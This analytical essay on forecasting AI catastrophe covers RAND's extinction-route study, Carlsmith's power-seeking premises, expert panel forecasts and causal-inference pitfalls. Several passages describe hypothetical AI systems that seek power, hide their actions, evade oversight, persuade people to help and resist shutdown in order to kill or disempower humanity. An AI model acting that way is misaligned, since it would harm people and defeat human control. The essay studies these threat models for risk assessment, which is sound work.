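In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They took three dangers that many people already regard as existential and worked out what an AI would have to do with each to kill every human being. They didn't consider whether an AI would try to do this, only whether it could succeed.

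The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes what they concluded about each route.

| Route | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction |
| Disease | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help bring it about |

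According to Vermeer, ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, because people would move to places that were still habitable. The climate route therefore requires a deliberate industrial effort on a huge scale. None of the three routes could lead to extinction by accident.

The team also found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
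- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
- It would need to keep running without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, it would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

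The best argument for naming a route, rather than giving only a probability, is that other people can then check it. An epidemiologist with no opinion about AI can still judge whether a disease could reach remote islands. Governments can also act on a named route. Vermeer, for example, recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

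RAND's conclusions don't apply directly to the draft question, though, because the team looked only at complete extinction. Under the draft question's threshold of 1 million survivors, a plague that left 800,000 people alive would count as destruction. An AI would therefore have much less need to hunt down isolated communities. It might not need to aim for extinction either. An AI that only wanted to stop people from interfering with it might kill enough of them to make the answer yes.

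### Predicting the winner without the moves

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the demand to specify how AI would kill people. According to Adler's review of the book, they distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. It is hard to predict the path of each molecule in a melting ice cube, because tiny differences would change the answer, but easy to predict that the ice cube will melt in a cup of water. Similarly, nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against you, but it is easy to predict that you will lose.

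Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish makes would have to play chess as well as it does. On this view, people should expect not to know the route if the AI is much better at planning than they are. Refuting particular routes may also not be very reassuring, because a superhuman AI can probably see any obstacle that a critic can see, and would choose a different plan.

Chess players can even put a number on the easy call. Their Elo ratings predict the share of points each side will take, and titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied them to a match between Stockfish, rated about 3549, and an amateur rated about 1100, namely titotal. The amateur's expected share is

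$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(3549-1100)/400}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300{,}000}$$

Then titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it.

| Pieces Stockfish started without | Share of games titotal won |
|---|---|
| One rook | About 2% |
| Two bishops | About 50% |
| The queen | About 90% |

With the extra queen, titotal avoided complicated tactics and traded pieces at every opportunity, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. Under the general argument that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent, titotal should have expected to lose this game too. By analogy, if people discovered a hostile AI early, they would have the world's armies on their side, while the AI would still depend on people for electricity and computers. But titotal concedes that the real world has secrets, betrayals and new technology, all of which favor the more intelligent side.

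Stockfish was a poor opponent for this test because it chooses its moves as if the other player will reply well, which is a bad way to catch up against someone who makes mistakes. Other programmers have since adapted Leela, another chess program, to play with missing pieces. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, it learned to exploit typical human weaknesses by playing against a model of how people play.

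Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games in which grandmasters and other strong players faced a version of Leela that starts without its queen, while the human starts without one knight. Each player had three minutes, plus one second per move. A queen is usually counted as nine points and a knight or bishop as three, so Leela starts six points behind. Stockfish was also six points behind when it lost half its games to titotal. But only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest grandmasters in the world at fast chess, finished ahead of Leela, with a score of 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32.

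Fast games favor Leela. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expects its results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute the human gets. The records of casual games may also overstate Leela's strength, because people who keep winning tend to move on to a harder setting. One commenter on those records had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, but beat Leela within about nine tries when it started without both bishops and both knights.

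So the easy call depends on what each side starts with as well as on how clever it is. A lone king can't deliver checkmate no matter who is playing it, and RAND's study in effect tests whether an AI would have enough pieces. But Leela's results show that a material advantage can also be overestimated. Someone who had seen only titotal's games would have thought that six points gave even an amateur a fair chance, yet six points wasn't enough for most grandmasters against a program designed to play at a material disadvantage.

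Chess ratings also come from millions of recorded games, and nobody has a rating for humanity against a superintelligence. The analogy doesn't show that an AI would oppose us, either. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that people would lose to a superintelligence that made long-term plans and didn't particularly want them to live happily, but wanted the book to defend its other assumptions much more fully. People could also lose without dying. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the easy call as loss of control over superhuman AI, which could leave billions of people alive.

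A forecast doesn't need to name the route, as the chess argument shows. But that argument supports a high probability for only one step, that a hostile superintelligence would get its way. The other steps need their own evidence.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can describe those steps without choosing a weapon, and then multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

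Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. These systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the deadline is 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
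| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power away from practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
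| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Small increases in the individual probabilities can double a product like this. For example, if the first five rise to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the result is 10.4 percent.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later had its Superforecasters assess the argument premise by premise. They put the probability of the catastrophe at about 1 percent, and their doubts were mostly about the later premises. Similarly, the doubters and the worried experts both expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would happen next.

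Carlsmith's route is more specific than "the AI finds a way" and much less specific than RAND's scenarios. Carlsmith specifies that the AI seeks power, but not which weapons it uses, if any. The route is too narrow for the draft question because it leaves out a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to start a plague. It is also too broad, because people can lose power permanently while more than a million of them stay alive.

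### Long chains and vivid stories

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

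The main mistake is to forget that each probability should assume that the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who survives the first of six stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chance of surviving the next should go up. If it rises from 50 to 80 percent for each of the remaining five stages, the chance of surviving all six is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16 percent, rather than the 1.6 percent that comes from giving every stage an even chance. Similarly, if AI systems have already done $1 trillion in damage while seeking power, people have evidently failed to control them, so a forecaster should be less confident that people will stop them before they take over.

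A chain of steps also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. If an AI could reach that outcome without controlling a large company, a forecaster who includes "the AI gains control of a large company" as a step will underestimate the risk, even if every probability in the chain is right. Metaculus users may have made some of these mistakes, since their forecasts for each step toward near-extinction multiply to 0.5 percent, a quarter of the probability they gave when asked directly.

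Adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each one makes it less likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The forecasters gave the invasion story a higher probability, although it includes the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. Similarly, a vivid account of an AI starting a plague by bribing a laboratory technician can seem more likely than the bare claim that an AI starts a plague.

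A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a good way to correct for this. Yudkowsky warns against doing this with a single chain of steps and treating the result as the whole risk. The best check is to also estimate the probability of the outcome directly, and to look for the reason if the two numbers differ by much.

### Adding the routes together

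When there are several routes, humanity has to escape all of them. If the routes are independent, so that one happening makes the others no more or less likely, the total probability is one minus the product of the chances of escaping each:

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-r)$$

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of three named routes, and r is the combined probability of all unnamed routes. Adding the four numbers gives nearly the same answer when they are small, but too high an answer when they are large. For example, three routes with a 40 percent chance each add up to 120 percent, while the formula gives 78 percent.

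Suppose a forecaster gives 2 percent to a plague, 0.5 percent to a nuclear war and 0.5 percent to a ruined climate, each caused by superhuman AI and leaving fewer than 1 million survivors. The total probability then depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks all the other routes are.

| Probability of all unnamed routes | Total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 22.4% |

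Two people could agree on the probability of every named route and still give totals of 3 and 22 percent, because they disagree about how much an AI could do that people haven't thought of. More research on pandemics would do little to settle that disagreement. A skeptic who counts only the routes someone can describe is assigning zero probability to all the others, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the danger comes from those.

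The routes are not independent, because most of them require a superhuman AI that is willing to kill people or that obeys someone who is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an AI exists and makes the attempt, and that each of three routes would then have an even chance of working. Each route has a 5 percent chance overall, so the formula for independent routes gives 14.3 percent, which is impossible because the attempt itself has only a 10 percent chance. Applying the formula only to the case where the AI makes the attempt gives 87.5 percent, and multiplying that by 10 percent gives the correct answer, 8.75 percent. Any step that all the routes share should therefore be counted once, at the start of the calculation.

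A combination of routes might succeed where each alone would fail. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, points out that a capable attacker might realistically use several methods together, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. A forecaster who examines the routes one at a time will miss such combinations unless the remainder includes them. The remainder should also include the gradual routes, in which AI weakens society over decades, unless they are listed separately.

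### Harms nobody has imagined

The remainder is hard to estimate because it covers events that nobody has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central problem in analyzing the risks of the most advanced AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet.

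Analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, whereas drug regulators mostly deal with known harms. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it costs to treat. Carpenter and colleagues point out that standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events that somebody can describe and tell apart, so probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list of events is incomplete. People also tend to judge future dangers by the worst they have already seen.

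They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The groups would repeat this process to keep identifying catastrophes that no one had imagined. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It gives insurers a precise description of a fictional attack, including the street corner and the wind direction, and the insurers must estimate their losses.

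The objection to probabilities is weaker for the draft question than for AI risk in general. "Superhuman AI reduces the population below 1 million by some route not on this list" describes an event well enough for a panel to recognize it afterward, even if nobody can picture it now. Forecasters can therefore assign a probability to the unlisted routes, but they lack evidence for choosing 1 percent rather than 20 percent.

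Repeated scenario writing would provide some evidence. Ten new groups of experts could each work for a month. Forecasters would have reason to lower the remainder if the groups kept returning to the same few routes, and to raise it if every group found a serious new one. This evidence would be limited, because human experts might all miss a route that a superhuman AI would find.

Naming a new route shouldn't by itself raise the total probability. A forecaster who has reserved 5 percent for unnamed routes, and then assigns 1 percent to a newly named one, should usually reduce the reserve to about 4 percent. People often don't make this reduction. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a list of specific causes a higher total probability than a general description that covers them all. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to restrain pessimism as well, because underwriters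 would have to put low numbers on implausible stories.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity could survive. It starts from a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first would be false if scientific barriers kept AI from becoming extremely powerful, or if humanity banned the research. The second would be false if the goals of extremely powerful systems kept them from destroying humanity, or if people could reliably detect and disable the systems with dangerous goals.

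In this method, destruction requires all four survival stories to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure. If each story has a 50 percent chance of failing once the others have failed, the probability of destruction is 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is 66 percent. So someone who finds all four stories weak can't consistently be relaxed about AI unless they have a fifth story.

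The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since each of his first five premises roughly corresponds to the failure of a survival story. The match is loose for the ban, because his premise is about incentives. His original numbers show where his 95 percent chance of survival came from.

| Survival story | Chance that it fails if those above it have failed | Share of all futures in which it saves humanity |
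|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 65% | 35% |
| A ban, or too little incentive | 80% | 13% |
| Harmless goals | 26% | 38% |
| Detecting and disabling dangerous systems | 40% | 8% |

More than a third of the futures are safe only because nobody can build the systems by 2070. That barrier may be temporary, whereas Cappelen and colleagues want stories in which humanity survives into the far future. A delay that lasts until 2100 is enough for a forecast to that year, but it is less likely than one that lasts until 2070.

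A list of survival stories can also be incomplete. RAND's original hypothesis, that people are too scattered for even a hostile AI to kill them all, doesn't fit easily under any of the four stories. Omitting a way to survive makes a forecast of destruction too high, just as omitting a route to destruction makes it too low. If a forecaster gets 3 percent from one list and 40 percent from the other, both lists are probably incomplete.

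### Turning routes into warning signs

A route is more useful to a forecaster if its early stages are visible. The *Conditional Trees* study, which supplied the question closest to this one, looked for such stages. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then usually asked the interviewee to describe one plausible path to it. The interviewee named a warning sign for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each sign stronger than the last, and estimated how likely extinction would be if that sign appeared.

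A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For example, they turned the worry that an AI might seek power into a question about whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something like hacking or taking control of financial accounts. They also adjusted thresholds when an answer seemed almost certain, because people learn nothing from seeing a sign that was sure to appear.

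McCaslin and colleagues then measured how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each sign would remove on average:

$$\frac{P(c)\,D(u_c, u) + (1-P(c))\,D(u_n, u)}{H(u)}$$

- P(c) is the probability that the sign appears.
- u is the forecaster's current probability of extinction, u_c is the probability if the sign appears, and u_n is the probability if it doesn't.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability has moved from the old one.
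- H(u) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with.

A sign scores well if it has a reasonable chance of appearing and would change the forecast a lot. One superforecaster gave a sign a 0.5 percent chance of appearing, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it did. If it didn't, the probability would have to fall to about 0.05 percent. By the formula, learning whether the sign appeared would remove 25 percent of that person's uncertainty, an exceptionally high score.

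After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and eleven experts assessed a shorter list of questions more carefully. For each sign, the table gives the average share of uncertainty it would remove, then the average factor by which its appearance would multiply the forecast. "Aligned" means that an AI reliably does what people intend.

| Sign | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 AI kills over 1 million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.3%, ×23 | Not asked |
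| By 2030 AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6%, ×13 | 1.3%, ×1.9 |
| By 2050 developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.6%, ×2.4 | 3.0%, ×1.4 |
| By 2030 experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.4%, ×1.9 | 0.2%, ×0.8 |
| By 2070 spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5%, ×1.3 | 10.2%, ×4.2 |
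| By 2070 no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.4%, ×0.8 | 14.7%, ×1.5 |

The superforecasters learned most from signs of actual harm, while the experts learned most from signs that alignment was failing. In the last row, the absence of capable and aligned AI by 2070 would make the experts worry more, presumably because they expect capable AI to exist anyway. It would make the superforecasters worry less, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they took it to mean that nobody had built AGI.

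A few individuals had a large influence on these averages. The superforecasters gave the sign with a million deaths about a 6 percent chance. Someone who holds that view would contradict themselves if they multiplied their forecast by more than about 17 when the sign appeared. The average factor of 23 therefore has to come from people who thought the deaths much less likely. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences in the signs' scores was statistically significant. The screening was also unreliable. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the experts' signs for 2030.

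Signs can be more informative together than separately. Seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of the first four signs in the table. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94 percent. It would rise to about 10 percent if all four signs appeared and fall to about 0.3 percent if none did. Even the 10 percent forecast is lower than the experts' existing forecast of 17 percent.

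The study's questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites, so starting from a route and working back to its early signs does seem to help. But a typical sign still removed only about 1 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty. Most of what would settle the disagreement will happen after 2030 or is something no one has listed.

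### Rewriting the route

The draft question should accept any route from the AI system to human deaths. If it listed the routes that count, the forecast would leave out the risk from all other routes, which for some forecasters is most of the risk. The question would also resolve to "no" if an AI killed people in an unexpected way that wasn't listed. The panel still has to find that the deaths would probably not have happened without the AI's acts, but it may be able to do that without reconstructing every step between those acts and the deaths.

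Forecasters should nevertheless show how their total divides among the routes. A reader could then see whether two people who both say 5 percent are worried about the same thing, and whether someone who says 0.1 percent has considered unnamed routes and dismissed them or has only forgotten them. Asking for the total first makes it less likely that a long list of routes will inflate it. After the rule about other sufficient causes, the question continues:

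Any route from those acts to the deaths counts, including a combination of routes or one that nobody described in advance. Forecasters first give one probability for the whole question, then divide it among disease, nuclear war, damage to the climate or the food supply, and everything else, including combinations.

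## Comparing worlds with faster and slower AI progress

To settle the draft question, someone has to work out what would probably have happened if the AI had not acted. Forecasters can avoid that problem by leaving the cause out of the question and estimating the probability of the same harm in two possible worlds, one where AI advances quickly and one where it advances slowly. They then take the difference.

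Online fraud is an easy example. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects the figure for 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, which is 52 percent more. To make this comparison, nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular fraud. (That could be hard to decide, since a swindler might have used a chatbot only to correct the spelling.)

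The method also suits harms that no inquiry could trace to one cause. The same experts estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters only have to predict how many remain democracies, not whether AI was to blame for the change, which historians could dispute for decades.

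### The panel and its scenarios

These forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia. Wave 9 of the survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and also included superforecasters and members of the public.

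The scenarios describe AI in 2030. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples from the panel's 2025 description of rapid progress, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

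The experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe so large that more than a tenth of the people alive on some date are dead five years later. The table shows their median estimates. The middle row, which assumes neither scenario, is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
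| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the deaths would reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that happened.

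The comparison measures the effect of AI's speed over the next few years rather than the effect of AI itself, because the slow scenario still includes AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario describes AI that is close to AGI or has already reached it. The problem is limited because panelists choose whichever scenario matches best, so a world with even less progress would still count as slow. But experts who took the description literally were imagining quite powerful AI. Slow progress until 2030 also doesn't rule out superhuman AI in 2060. The 2 percent therefore includes a good deal of AI risk.

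Using a measured score as the condition avoids arguments about what "slow" means. The institute also has four leading AI models forecast these risks. Each model predicted the highest score that any AI would have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then forecast the risk assuming that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its prediction. This raised the forecast of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Anyone can check within months whether the condition was met. However, a somewhat higher score is a much smaller change than going from an assistant to an AI that surpasses the best humans.

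### Taking the cause out completely

The experts' estimates of 2 and 10 percent still depend on how the AI's causal role is described. The institute describes the catastrophe both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related". A plague that a terrorist designed with an AI's help is related to AI, but some experts would say that the terrorist, not the AI, directly caused it.

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median for 2100 was 15 percent. The institute then divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

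The experts who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

The first group may well be right that AI will be involved in everything. By 2080 it will probably help to run most hospitals, farms and armies, as electricity does today. But electricity was involved in every part of the Covid-19 pandemic, and hardly anyone would say that it caused the pandemic. An expert who attributes every catastrophe involving AI to AI will arrive at a share close to 100 percent, even if AI makes catastrophes no more likely. The any-cause forecasts avoid this problem because they will be the same in both worlds if AI is everywhere but doesn't change the risk of catastrophe.

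Taken literally, the definition includes the roughly 300 million people who would die within five years anyway, so about 520 million extra deaths would meet it. This affects both scenarios, so it distorts the difference between the forecasts less than it distorts either one.

Leaving out the cause doesn't work for smaller disasters. In Wave 9 the experts gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that such an event, if it came, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which puts the experts' probability for 2035 at about 0.62 × 0.5, or 31 percent. Most often they expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. (In the 2022 tournament,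 superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than the specialists did. Evidently they don't doubt that AI can kill people, only that it will kill nearly everyone.)

Without the words "AI-driven", the answer to this question would be about 100 percent in both worlds, because disasters that kill 50 people happen many times a year. The difference between the worlds would be about zero no matter how dangerous AI was. For harms this common, forecasters have to compare totals, such as the number of disasters or the FBI's figure for losses.

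### What the differences measure

To compare the any-cause forecasts, we also need one for slow progress, which we can estimate roughly from the other figures. If AI's 2 percent is about 30 percent of the total, the total is 2/0.3, or about 7 percent. This is consistent with the experts' 10 percent for any cause when they assumed no scenario, because that forecast should fall between those for slow and rapid progress.

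| Probability by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from anything else | About 5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | About 7% | 15% |

The simplest measure is the difference in risk between the scenarios. The risk of AI-related catastrophes is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress. This difference is useful to someone deciding how much to spend on slowing AI down, because it is an estimate of how much risk there might be to remove.

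Epidemiologists often use the attributable fraction instead:

$$\frac{\text{risk with} - \text{risk without}}{\text{risk with}}$$

For AI-related catastrophes, this fraction is (10 − 2)/10, or 80 percent. The same formula gave the probability that an AI had made the difference to a terrorist group, but here rapid progress replaces the AI's help. If an AI-related catastrophe happens in the rapid world, there is an 80 percent chance that it would not have happened with slow progress, assuming rapid progress causes the whole difference and never prevents such a catastrophe. For catastrophes from any cause, the fraction is (15 − 7)/15, or 53 percent.

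AI's share of the risk in the rapid world is 10/15, or 67 percent. This is higher than 53 percent because it includes the 2 points of AI risk that would exist even with slow progress. In a world with no AI, only the 5 percent risk from other dangers would remain, assuming AI doesn't affect them. Comparing the rapid world with that one would give an attributable fraction of (15 − 5)/15, also 67 percent.

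So the same forecasts could yield the claim that AI is responsible for 80, 53 or 67 percent of the risk. Fractions can also make a small risk look large. The attributable fraction for AI-related catastrophes by 2030 is 92 percent, but the gap is less than one percentage point.

All of these calculations use medians, which don't subtract exactly. Suppose that there are only three experts.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
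|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Expert B | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| Expert C | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 2 points |

The medians are 2 and 10 percent, as in Wave 9, but the median difference between each expert's two answers is only 2 points. The safe method is to calculate the difference for each person and then take the median, as the institute did with AI's share of the risk. That share happens to match the ratio of the medians, which is mildly reassuring, but the 7 percent and everything calculated from it are still approximate.

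### Risks that AI lowers

AI could also prevent catastrophes, for example by designing a vaccine in time to stop a plague or detecting an asteroid that people had missed. The 8-point gap for AI-related catastrophes is a gross figure because it leaves out these benefits. The net figure is the difference between the any-cause forecasts, 15 − 7, which is also about 8 points.

The two figures agree because the risk from everything else is about 5 percent in both worlds. This is a little surprising, since rapid progress is supposed to include new cures for cancer and so might also make natural pandemics less dangerous. Perhaps the experts thought it would make wars more dangerous by about as much, or perhaps they didn't adjust the other risks at all. The estimate is also rough, so the risk could differ by a point or two between the two worlds.

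Suppose instead that rapid progress cut the other risks from 5 to 2 percent. The any-cause forecast would fall to 12 percent and the net increase to 5 points, while the gross increase would stay at 8. If rapid progress reduced other risks by more than it increased the risk from AI, it would make the world safer overall, even if AI became the greatest danger.

A causal clause counts the catastrophes that AI causes but not the ones it prevents, because those never happen and no panel will investigate them. The draft question is therefore about gross risk. That is right for someone who wants to know whether superhuman AI will destroy humanity, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know the net risk.

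A comparison of faster and slower AI progress would also need to consider ordinary deaths, even though they don't affect the chance of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts for rapid progress in the next survey included more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

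### An epidemic as the harm

"Rapid progress" covers many abilities at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* linked one harm to particular abilities. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

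The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if an AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems that come up in laboratory experiments. The question doesn't mention AI as a cause of the epidemic, so nobody would have to find out whether the person responsible had used a chatbot.

The attributable fraction seems to be (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80 percent, but that is slightly too low. The 0.3 percent is an overall forecast, which already allows for the possibility that AI will have the ability. If an expert thought there was a 10 percent chance of this, the risk without the ability, r, must satisfy

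$$0.1 \times 1.5\% + 0.9 \times r = 0.3\%$$

so r is about 0.17 percent and the attributable fraction is 89 percent. An expert with these two forecasts can't consistently have given the ability more than a 20 percent chance, since 0.2 × 1.5 percent already makes 0.3 percent.

Most participants expected that AI would not match a group of top virologists until after 2030, but tests in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

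Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that the experts should then have raised their estimate of the annual risk to 1.5 percent. But they could also reasonably have concluded that passing the test meant less than they had thought. Experts who expected no AI to pass the test until 2030 probably imagined that one able to pass it in 2026 would be astonishing in other ways too, yet when an AI did pass, the world looked much the same.

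The organization Active Site later ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also said they would associate a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. Presumably they expected the risk to rise less than fivefold because an attacker needs more than laboratory skills.

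### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

In a randomized trial of an AI system, researchers randomly choose who gets to use it. The groups are otherwise alike, so if one does better by more than luck can explain, the AI is the reason. Nobody can randomly assign rapid AI progress to some worlds and slow progress to others. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress is imagining the kind of world where it tends to happen, which may differ from a slow one in other ways.

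Astral Codex Ten uses an election to illustrate the problem. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but that could be because a bad economy helped them win. The forecast would be accurate, but voters couldn't learn from it whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

With AI, rivalry between great powers could have the same effect, because it might both speed up AI and make war more likely. Suppose that such a rivalry has an even chance of developing. With it, AI progress has an 80 percent chance of being rapid, and the risk of a catastrophe is 15 percent whether progress is rapid or slow. Without it, rapid progress has a 20 percent chance and the risk is 5 percent, again at either speed. Most rapid worlds then have the rivalry and most slow ones don't, so

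$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{rapid}) = 0.8 \times 15\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 13\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow}) = 0.2 \times 15\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 7\%$$

The forecasts differ by 6 points even though the speed of AI progress has no effect on the risk. A government that slowed AI progress because of this difference would not have reduced the risk.

The comparison can also err by understating the danger from AI. A war that destroyed the factories making advanced chips would slow AI progress and might kill a great many people. Some slow worlds would then be slow because of a catastrophe, which raises the forecast of catastrophe from any cause in slow worlds and narrows the gap between them and fast ones.

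To find the effect of an intervention, a forecaster has to keep the other causes at their usual probabilities. Judea Pearl's notation writes "do" for something that somebody brings about, as opposed to something that merely turns out to be the case:

$$P(C \mid do(R)) = \sum_z P(C \mid R, z)\,P(z)$$

- C is the catastrophe.
- R is rapid progress.
- z stands for each possible state of the other causes, in this example rivalry or no rivalry.

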